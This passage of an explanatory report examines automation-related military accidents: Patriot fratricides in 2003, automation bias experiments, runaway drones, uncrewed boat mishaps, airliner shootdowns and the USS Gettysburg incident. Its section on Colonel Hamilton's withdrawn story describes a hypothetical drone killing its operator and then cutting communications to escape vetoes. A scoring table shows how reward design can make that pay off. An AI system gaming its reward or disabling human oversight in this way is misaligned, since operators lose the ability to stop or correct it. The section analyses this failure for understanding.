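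The British summary describes the crew making a decision and launching, which suggests that a person chose to fire, but it does not specify the firing mode. Hawley's later account implies that batteries were using automatic mode at this stage of the war. In that mode, the crew would have decided whether to stop the launch.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. The British account is more convincing, because the missing transponder reply could lead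 to a launch only if the classification criteria and the rules of engagement allowed it.

### The F-16, 24 March

The day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, another crew's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

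In this case the aircraft's pilot misidentified a friendly radar, believing, according to the Defense Science Board, that the battery was an enemy missile system. The newsletter Trench Art, which draws on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, quotes another F-16 pilot as saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Lambeth wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system.

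Little else about the battery is public. The missing details include whether it had queried the F-16's transponder, what links it had to other units and how long the pilot had to decide. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. It gives no source, so the claim is weak evidence about the firing mode.

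### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the aim was to get a "second look" before Patriot fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on the way back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook an aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reached the same conclusion and judged that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the aircraft was a missile.

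According to Central Command's summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says instead that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), a report by a Dallas television station, had already given much the same account from unnamed Army sources, so Hawley's version is probably correct. The safeguard against a mistaken launch depended on everyone understanding that a launcher made ready in automatic mode would fire.

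The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that he saw two missiles launch and died six seconds later. The soldiers also had only seconds, and Patriot fired before they could check data that, according to Riggs, would have shown whether the target was moving as fast as a missile.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The investigation had also found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary did not identify the procedures. This finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

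### How several radars could create a missile

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had criticised the Army's claims about Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War. He suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that Patriot radars located close together had created tracks of missiles that did not exist.

As with the Moon's echoes at Thule in 1960, the error would come from matching an echo to the wrong pulse. If a second radar of the same type sent a pulse slightly later, and that pulse also bounced off the aircraft and reached the first radar, the first radar would treat it as a late echo of its own pulse and calculate too great a distance. In one of Postol's examples, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves the distance to allow for the return journey, so it places a "ghost" 15 kilometres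 beyond the aircraft.

The ghost lies on the same line of sight as the aircraft, so it also appears higher and can seem to move faster. If an aircraft 10 kilometres away crosses the radar's view at 250 metres a second, a ghost 25 kilometres away must cross at 625 metres a second to stay in line with it. Postol showed that for some altitudes and some distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and descent could match those of an Iraqi short-range missile.

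The official evidence on the F/A-18 partly supports him. Hawley, who worked on the Army's assessment of the shootdowns, writes that the system reported a false ballistic missile track "later attributable to radar electromagnetic interference", but does not say that the interference came from other Patriots. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention false tracks, though its full report is classified. Central Command's summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile.

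Postol also thought something was wrong with how the interceptors homed in on their targets. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes him saying that two of them had locked on to aircraft far from the paths of their supposed targets. Hawley's explanation of White's death fits this. The PAC-3, the newer type of Patriot missile, switches on its own radar as it nears the target. In Hawley's account, the radar detected no incoming missile, and the PAC-3 hit White's F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". If so, IFF could hardly have saved White, because a query about a ghost would get no reply even if his transponder was working. No public account reports whether it was.

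One part of Postol's theory needs more explanation, because with only two radars, the two batteries would not normally have seen the same ghost. The timing difference that puts a ghost too far from one radar puts it too near the other by the same amount. A third radar could have affected both, or the computers could have wrongly matched two different false tracks, but the public evidence does not show which, if either, happened. The theory also does not explain the loss of the Tornado, because the British inquiry found that the battery had tracked the real aircraft, whose flight path met the criteria for a missile.

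False tracks were a wider problem. Before the invasion, Riggs had accompanied the battalion that later shot down White and had seen non-existent missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F-18. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. None of the battalion's data recorders was working on 2 April, which made the events nearly impossible to reconstruct. Patriot units at Dhahran had also gone without recorders in 1991.

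### Two ways to count the errors

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and hit at least eight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same 30 days. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate could be deadly. If each of 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and one fatal mistake per million would have caused two or three shootdowns. The actual number of observations is unknown, because no unit saw every flight and some saw the same aircraft repeatedly, but the board also thought it was in the millions.

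Hawley counted engagements instead. Of the 11 targets that American Patriots engaged, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. This is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of all detected aircraft that Patriot misclassified. A commander deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire needs a measure more like Hawley's.

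The board identified three main weaknesses:

- Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

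It recommended giving operators more control. After White's death, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm in 2003.

### Supervision as a skill

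In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Hawley argues that automation had changed the operators' job without the Army noticing. A person who tracks and engages targets by hand practises those skills constantly, but a person supervising an automated system rarely practises intervening. Intervening well requires a deeper understanding of the software, including the situations in which it fails. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would reduce the need for training.

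Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* mentions an exercise in March 2000 in which Patriot targeted friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, operator training did not include these findings. Crews practised set routines, which an Army board criticised as "rote drills", and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. It had reduced the training and experience of its crews after the 1991 war.

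Hawley has an interest in this conclusion, because he had warned the Army about it in 1992, but the Defense Science Board and the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training. Hawley also blamed his own profession, writing that its specialists had spent years assessing Patriot's controls and displays and had missed the "elephants in the middle of the room". His paper was finally published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*.

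He wants much better training, but he also says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If that is right, training can reduce the errors but cannot justify relying on the supervisor as the main safeguard. Tighter classification criteria and working data links would have helped the Tornado's crew no matter how alert the soldiers were.

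### Was it automation bias?

Hawley's answer is yes, but it is unclear how much evidence against the machine's report was available for the crews to neglect. The battery that shot down the Tornado had one unanswered IFF query, no air picture and a symbol showing an incoming missile. It did not have most of the evidence that might have changed its crew's minds.

White's case is harder to judge. The battalion that killed him knew that Patriot could report missiles that did not exist, so it did not trust the system blindly. According to Riggs's sources, this track looked unlike any false one the soldiers had seen, and several batteries were reporting it. That gave them a reason to believe it, but they gave too much weight to agreement between machines that ran the same software and could share the same fault. They may also have wanted to confirm an attack they expected, as in the scenario fulfilment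 suggested for the *Vincennes*, because intelligence officers had predicted chemical attacks around Karbala.

Other crews did question the system. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen began to show White's companion as a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the crew that shot White down, and they waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once, lost contact with its command centre and held fire. These accounts come from Riggs's unnamed sources, but they suggest that people were more willing to doubt the system when they had more time or had recently seen it fail.

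Controlled experiments can separate these influences better than an investigation can. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a classic experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that told them when an instrument needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students who had it followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

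Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to Patriot's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and tested whether advice from a person or an AI system changed their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is consistent with Hawley's concern about brief training, which may teach soldiers to trust a system without teaching them enough to doubt it. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not show that teaching someone more would reduce the bias.

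*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Training clearly did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. But the other group received unaltered advice rather than none, so some of the gap may reflect the help they got from it rather than excessive trust by the first group.

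These experiments show that an aid can cause mistakes that similar people would not make without it. They cannot show how often a Patriot crew would make such mistakes, because the researchers chose how often the aid failed and the participants were in no danger. Fear could make a soldier check more carefully, but it could also make waiting seem more dangerous than firing. In the student experiment, the correct information was always on the screen, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check.

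The Army's trial of new Patriot software in 2006 came closer to combat conditions, because it used soldiers and the real system. The designers had meant the software to correct many of the problems of 2003, but Hawley found that simulated fratricides, and the lost or mismatched tracks that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He had also watched the unit prepare, and its soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The trial therefore showed that the new software was not enough, but not how well properly trained supervisors would have done.

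## Uncrewed aircraft out of control, and the 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

The crew of an uncrewed aircraft can intervene only while the radio link to it works. If the link fails, the aircraft should follow preprogrammed instructions, but in several documented cases it did not. These accidents are less famous than a 2023 story about a simulated drone that attacked its operator. The US Air Force officer who told that story soon withdrew it.

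### What the aircraft does when the link fails

Pilots fly large military drones from ground stations over two radio links, usually by satellite. One carries commands to the aircraft, and the other brings back data about its movements and condition. The links can drop out, usually for only a few seconds, if the aircraft banks too sharply or descends too fast. The usual precaution, according to *War zones*, a Washington Post investigation into American drone crashes, is for the aircraft to circle until the link returns and, as a last resort, fly back to its base by itself.

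In July 2008 a ground station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators, a type of armed American drone, over Afghanistan. When the power returned several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared.

An aircraft needs an accurate position to follow a preset route, and usually gets it from navigation satellites. A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 kilometres away produces a signal a million times stronger than that of an equally powerful satellite 20,000 kilometres away, which is about how far away navigation satellites are. If the jammer blocks only the command link, the aircraft should circle and then go home. If it also blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors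 build up, and it may not find the way. A heading error of 5 degrees would put it almost 9 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres.

Programming an aircraft to circle or fly home when it loses its link can fail because of faults in the aircraft or the ground station, even without jamming. In March 2016 a Predator crashed after its link failed and came back, because the ground station did not alert the crew that they had control again, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Predator Crash Linked To Lost Datalink*. A link can also fail when neither circling nor flying home would help. A US Air Force accident report from 2023 describes a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, that lost its link seconds after touching down. A lost-link program designed for high speeds then took over the engine setting, and the accident cost $21.5 million.

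### Runaway aircraft, 2009 to 2024

On 13 September 2009 operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, a US Air Force F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reported no civilian injuries. A spokesman quoted in Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* would not speculate about the cause. A lost link alone should have made the aircraft circle or turn back, so something else had probably failed too.

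On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, strayed into restricted airspace near Washington during a test flight. Operators in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The aircraft should have returned to base but flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction before the operators switched to another ground station and regained control. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy had found a "software anomaly" and restricted the aircraft's use. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action had contributed. Despite the headline, the helicopter did not attack anything.

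In January 2017 an Army Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, lost contact almost immediately after launch in southern Arizona. According to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), its software should have handled the loss of contact, for example by returning the drone to the launch site. Soldiers searched nearby but didn't find it, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated. Nine or ten days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree in Colorado, 623 miles away.

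Fortune (2017) found the 623-mile distance puzzling because the Shadow's normal range was 77 miles, but that figure probably describes how far away a ground station can control it. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* says the Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, and at 75 miles an hour it would cover the distance in a little over eight. The Army wrongly assumed that the aircraft had stopped flying when it lost contact.

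The evidence for the Russian case is weaker. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, over Ukrainian-held territory. Videos showed the attack, although Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type of fighter. According to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, Britain's defence ministry thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and chosen to destroy it. Nobody outside Russia has established how it lost control, and RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) described the explanations as speculation. Jamming and an ordinary malfunction are both possible.

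### How common lost links are

The Washington Post obtained records of 418 major crashes of American military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. In more than a quarter of "the worst crashes", crews had lost or had trouble with their links to the aircraft. That is about 50 crashes if the phrase refers to the 194 most serious accidents. The military withheld basic details of the other 224, which would have made it difficult to include them in the count.

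The number of crashes caused by a lost link is probably smaller, because an electrical failure can both bring down an aircraft and cut off its radio. Most lost links did not end in a crash. Several pilots told investigators they were so used to lost links that they worried only when one lasted several minutes.

The aircraft also became more reliable. The Predator's rate of the most serious accidents was 13.7 per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years. From 2009 it was 4.79, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter.

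More recent counts give less detail about lost links. *Military drone crash data undermines MoD case to fly Protector drones* (2019), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, counted an average of two large military drone crashes a month over the previous decade. It lists lost links among the causes but gives a cause for only about half of the crashes. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counts at least 35 Reapers lost over a few years, but combines accidents with combat losses.

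### Uncrewed boats and jets in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent accidents had more to do with control software than with lost links. On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed boat's engine started while a support boat was towing the vessel out of a Californian harbour. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

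*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives a fuller explanation. The boat was a GARC, a 16-foot craft made by BlackSea Technologies, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the boat towing it. It sped off with the tow line still attached. The rule explains why the GARC sped off, but not why it then turned and headed at speed towards the capsized boat. Another captain steered his own boat into its path, and a third boat rescued the man in the water.

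L3Harris said the operator did not work for it. But the operator's mistake was dangerous only because one message could release the lock while the boat was under tow, and because the towboat's captain had no way to take control. After the accident, engineers added a clear display of the boat's mode and a physical button to block accidental commands.

Drone boats can also cause accidents by stopping. In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats with software from Anduril when the boats rejected their inputs and idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post based on a Wall Street Journal article, says crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

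In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Jeans of Reuters cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed this collision and the June capsizing to software failures and human error. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. A year later the Navy used the GARC in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

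The Air Force's new jet-powered combat drones have had software trouble too. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Both affect how sharply an aircraft responds when its control surfaces move, so an autopilot with the wrong values can correct too much or too little. The explanation for the crash is the manufacturer's, but the Air Force took part in the review. Flights resumed in May with changed software. By December the YFQ-42A had fired live missiles (Greenbaum, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*, 2026).

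### Colonel Hamilton's simulated drone

In all these accidents a machine went the wrong way, crashed or stopped. Nobody has shown that any of these machines chose a target, as some analysts think a drone did in Libya in 2020. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a worse case, in which a drone attacked its operator.

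Hamilton described a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said, in the version quoted by DroneXL (2023). In his account, the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send vetoes.

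The Society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), called this "one simulated test", and a screenshot of the summary spread quickly online. Even Hamilton's original version described only a computer simulation, though some readers may have thought that a person had died.

The Air Force denied that it had run such a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that the Society added a correction on 2 June. In it, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, because the outcome was plausible anyway. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated (The War Zone carried the full correction).

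Hamilton was the only known source for the simulation, and after he withdrew his account, no evidence remained that it had taken place. People believed his first version because he was responsible for AI testing and described the events in the past tense. The Air Force also had an obvious interest in denying them. A cover-up is conceivable, but the claim would need support, such as a second witness or the simulation's data.

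### How a scoring rule could reward the attack

The story illustrates a real problem in reinforcement learning. In this method, developers let a program try different actions, score the results and adjust the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the score leaves out something the developers care about, training can produce behaviour they did not want. OpenAI described a harmless case in 2016, in which a program learning a boat-racing video game scored well by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

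Suppose a simulated drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator would veto four of the strikes. The drone can fire unless a veto arrives, which blocks the weapon. It gets no points for obeying a veto. The table compares three ways the drone could behave under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Obey the vetoes | Kill the operator first | Cut communications first |
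|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 200 for killing the operator | 60 | −100 | 100 |
| 10 points only for each approved site destroyed, minus 200 for killing the operator | 60 | −200 | 0 |

Under the first rule, each veto keeps the drone from earning 10 points, so getting rid of the operator raises its score from 60 to 100. The penalty in the second rule makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still score 100 by cutting communications. The developers could penalize that too, but they would have to anticipate every other way to block a veto. The third rule avoids this problem because the drone gets no points without approval. However, a drone that hid signs of civilians near a site might get all ten approved and score 100.

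If the drone in this example happens to hit the operator during training and its score rises, the training makes that action more likely. This does not require the drone to resent the operator or understand what a person is.

But the attack would raise the drone's score only if the drone could fire unless told not to, as it can when a person is on the loop. If it needed approval to fire, killing the operator would leave it unable to score. According to the Society's summary, the human gave the "final go/no-go", which leaves unclear which arrangement Hamilton meant. Someone would also have had to include the operator and the communications tower in the simulation as objects the drone could destroy, and run the training long enough for the drone to discover that destroying them raised its score.

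## Air-defence shootdowns by mistake, 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and 2024, air-defence missiles brought down three airliners and killed 512 people. Air-defence crews and fighter pilots also fired on friendly military aircraft. Nobody has shown that any of the weapons selected a target by itself, but in several cases the people firing relied on equipment that gave them wrong or incomplete information.

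| Flight | Date and place | Killed | On board | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines MH17 | 17 July 2014, eastern Ukraine | 298 | 298 | Buk |
| Ukraine International PS752 | 8 January 2020, near Tehran | 176 | 176 | Tor |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | 25 December 2024, hit near Grozny in Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan | 38 | 67 | Russian missiles, reportedly from a Pantsir |

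Airliners do not carry the encrypted codes used by military identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, so an air-defence crew must recognise an airliner from its civil transponder, the flight schedule, air traffic controllers' reports or its behaviour.

### MH17 and a launcher on its own

MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur at 33,000 feet, over an area where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian government. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that a Buk missile had exploded just outside the cockpit. An international team of police and prosecutors traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and a Dutch court accepted the main findings when it convicted three men in 2022. Russia denies involvement and has at different times blamed a Ukrainian fighter and a Ukrainian Buk.

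A full Buk unit has a search radar and a command vehicle, which give the launchers a wide view of the sky and assign their targets. Each launcher also has its own radar and can fire alone. The launcher in the investigators' photographs and videos was travelling without the other vehicles. Its crew could have seen a target's distance, height, speed and course, but only in a limited part of the sky.

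Soon after MH17 crashed, separatist social media pages announced that an Antonov An-26, a Ukrainian military transport, had been destroyed. MH17 was flying at about 900 kilometres an hour, roughly twice an An-26's cruising speed, and higher than an An-26 can fly. The launcher's data should therefore have ruled out an An-26, though not one of Ukraine's larger jet transports.

The number of airliners overhead was a better clue, but a launcher operating alone could not easily show its crew how many there were. Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and 160 airliners crossed the area that day before controllers closed the rest. An aircraft at MH17's height was therefore far more likely to be civilian than military. Nobody has publicly identified the crew or obtained their account, so the usual explanation, that they took MH17 for a military aircraft, is an inference.

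### PS752 and the misaligned Tor

Almost everything known about the missile crew that shot down PS752 comes from Iran. The airliner took off from Tehran for Kyiv a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and Iranian air defences were expecting a counterattack. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted that a Revolutionary Guard unit had fired two missiles. A general said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

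The Tor is a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority (2021), the crew had moved the vehicle without resetting its reference for north, which left an error of about 105 degrees. The airport lay south-east of the unit, at a bearing of very roughly 145 degrees. With the error added, the airliner would have appeared at roughly 250 degrees, in the west-south-west, and its north-westerly course would have looked north-easterly. An aircraft leaving Tehran's airport would have seemed to be approaching the capital from the west.

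The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach his command centre. Iran's investigators found that he then fired without the permission the rules required. If so, the procedure included a human check outside the vehicle, and the operator bypassed it when the link failed.

The misalignment explains the apparent direction of the threat but not the whole mistake, because rotating the picture does not change a target's height or speed. PS752 was climbing after take-off, whereas cruise missiles usually fly low. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning. PS752 had taken off almost an hour late, so a timetable alone might have misled the crew, as one did the crew of the *Vincennes*.

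Canada, which lost 55 citizens, appointed a forensic team that found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking people without explaining why senior officials had left the airspace open. An Ontario judge had ruled a month earlier that the missile launches were intentional. The flight recorders cannot settle the dispute because they recorded what happened on the aircraft, not what the Tor displayed. Iran's account is plausible and fits the geometry, but outsiders have not been able to check the unit's data.

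### Flight 8243 and the drones over Grozny

Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was trying to land at Grozny in fog while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Its satellite navigation had failed, probably because of jamming. After something struck the aircraft, the pilots lost most of their normal controls and flew across the Caspian Sea to Aktau, where the plane crashed. Twenty-nine people survived.

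Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 described holes made in the aircraft by metal objects from outside but did not name a weapon. President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan had already said that Russia had shot the aircraft down by accident. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He mentioned the Ukrainian drones and technical failures in the Russian air defences but did not explain what had failed.

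The Azerbaijani outlet Minval published a statement attributed to the commander of a Pantsir, a short-range gun and missile system, saying he had received a telephone order to fire at a target he could not see in the fog. If the statement is genuine, his superiors may have misidentified the target. Nobody has independently confirmed the statement. Putin's admission does not show whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a real drone too close to the airliner.

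Jamming may have made identification harder. Airliners broadcast a position that they get from satellite navigation, so jamming aimed at drones can also remove or corrupt that position. No published evidence shows that this affected the decision to fire.

Closing the airspace would have protected all three flights, even with the same weapons and crews. Ukraine had closed too little of its airspace, and Iran had closed none around the airport. Aliyev said Russia closed the airspace over Grozny only after the missiles had damaged the aircraft.

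### Allies without a shared answer

Military aircraft can be just as hard to recognise when allies do not share codes or flight plans. In September 2018 Syrian forces firing an S-200 missile at Israeli F-16s instead shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft off the Syrian coast, killing all 15 people on board. The S-200 follows radar energy reflected from its target, and a large propeller aircraft reflects much more than a small fighter.

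Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using the Il-20 as cover. Israel denied this and blamed indiscriminate Syrian fire. Russia's defence minister responded by promising Syria automated command equipment that would let Syrian crews recognise Russian aircraft, which suggests that identification had been a weakness.

In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The drone was not sending an identification signal, and when the Germans asked their allies whether it was theirs, none claimed it. Both missiles failed for technical reasons and fell into the sea. From the known facts, poor coordination between allies seems to have caused the mistake, and there is no sign that automation did.

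### The Gettysburg and its own jets

Ten months later, in the same sea, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the *Harry S. Truman*. The *Gettysburg* belongs to the same class as the *Vincennes* and also uses Aegis. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its two airmen had ejected, and the other missed by about 100 feet.

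The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The crew also targeted a third American aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Business Insider.

The confusion began hours before the *Gettysburg* fired. Air Force Times reports that the *Truman* launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time. From about 6 until just after 9, the *Gettysburg*'s crew had no Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share tracks and report their own positions. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and phoned his superiors to object.

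The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence but had not taken part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that many of the cruiser's watch team did not know when the aircraft would leave or return. By 11:25 p.m., people on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still approaching the carrier looked hostile to them.

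Other equipment could have corrected the mistake, but much of it was impaired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

The IFF system had several intermittent faults. It showed old ("stale") replies in place of current ones, sometimes did not display Mode 5 replies at all, and failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A jet could therefore answer a query correctly and still appear as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, as these two did.

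Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day, or about once every two hours. But the watch had just changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty.

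An invented example shows why that mattered. If working IFF gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets and never from a missile, no reply multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 50. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, no reply only roughly doubles those odds. The new operators saw the same blank result whether or not IFF was faulty, and they would have given it far too much weight.

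Some evidence still pointed to friendly aircraft. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as citing "multiple data points" but does not list them. One may have been speed, since a jet landing on a carrier flies at most at about half the speed of a typical anti-ship cruise missile.

The pilot of the first jet watched the missile rise and thought it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards him. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, a legal officer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a contact others had labelled a missile had friendly symbols on it. The officer running the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Only an order within the first minute could have stopped the second launch, so the delay endangered the third aircraft more than the second.

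### Training or equipment

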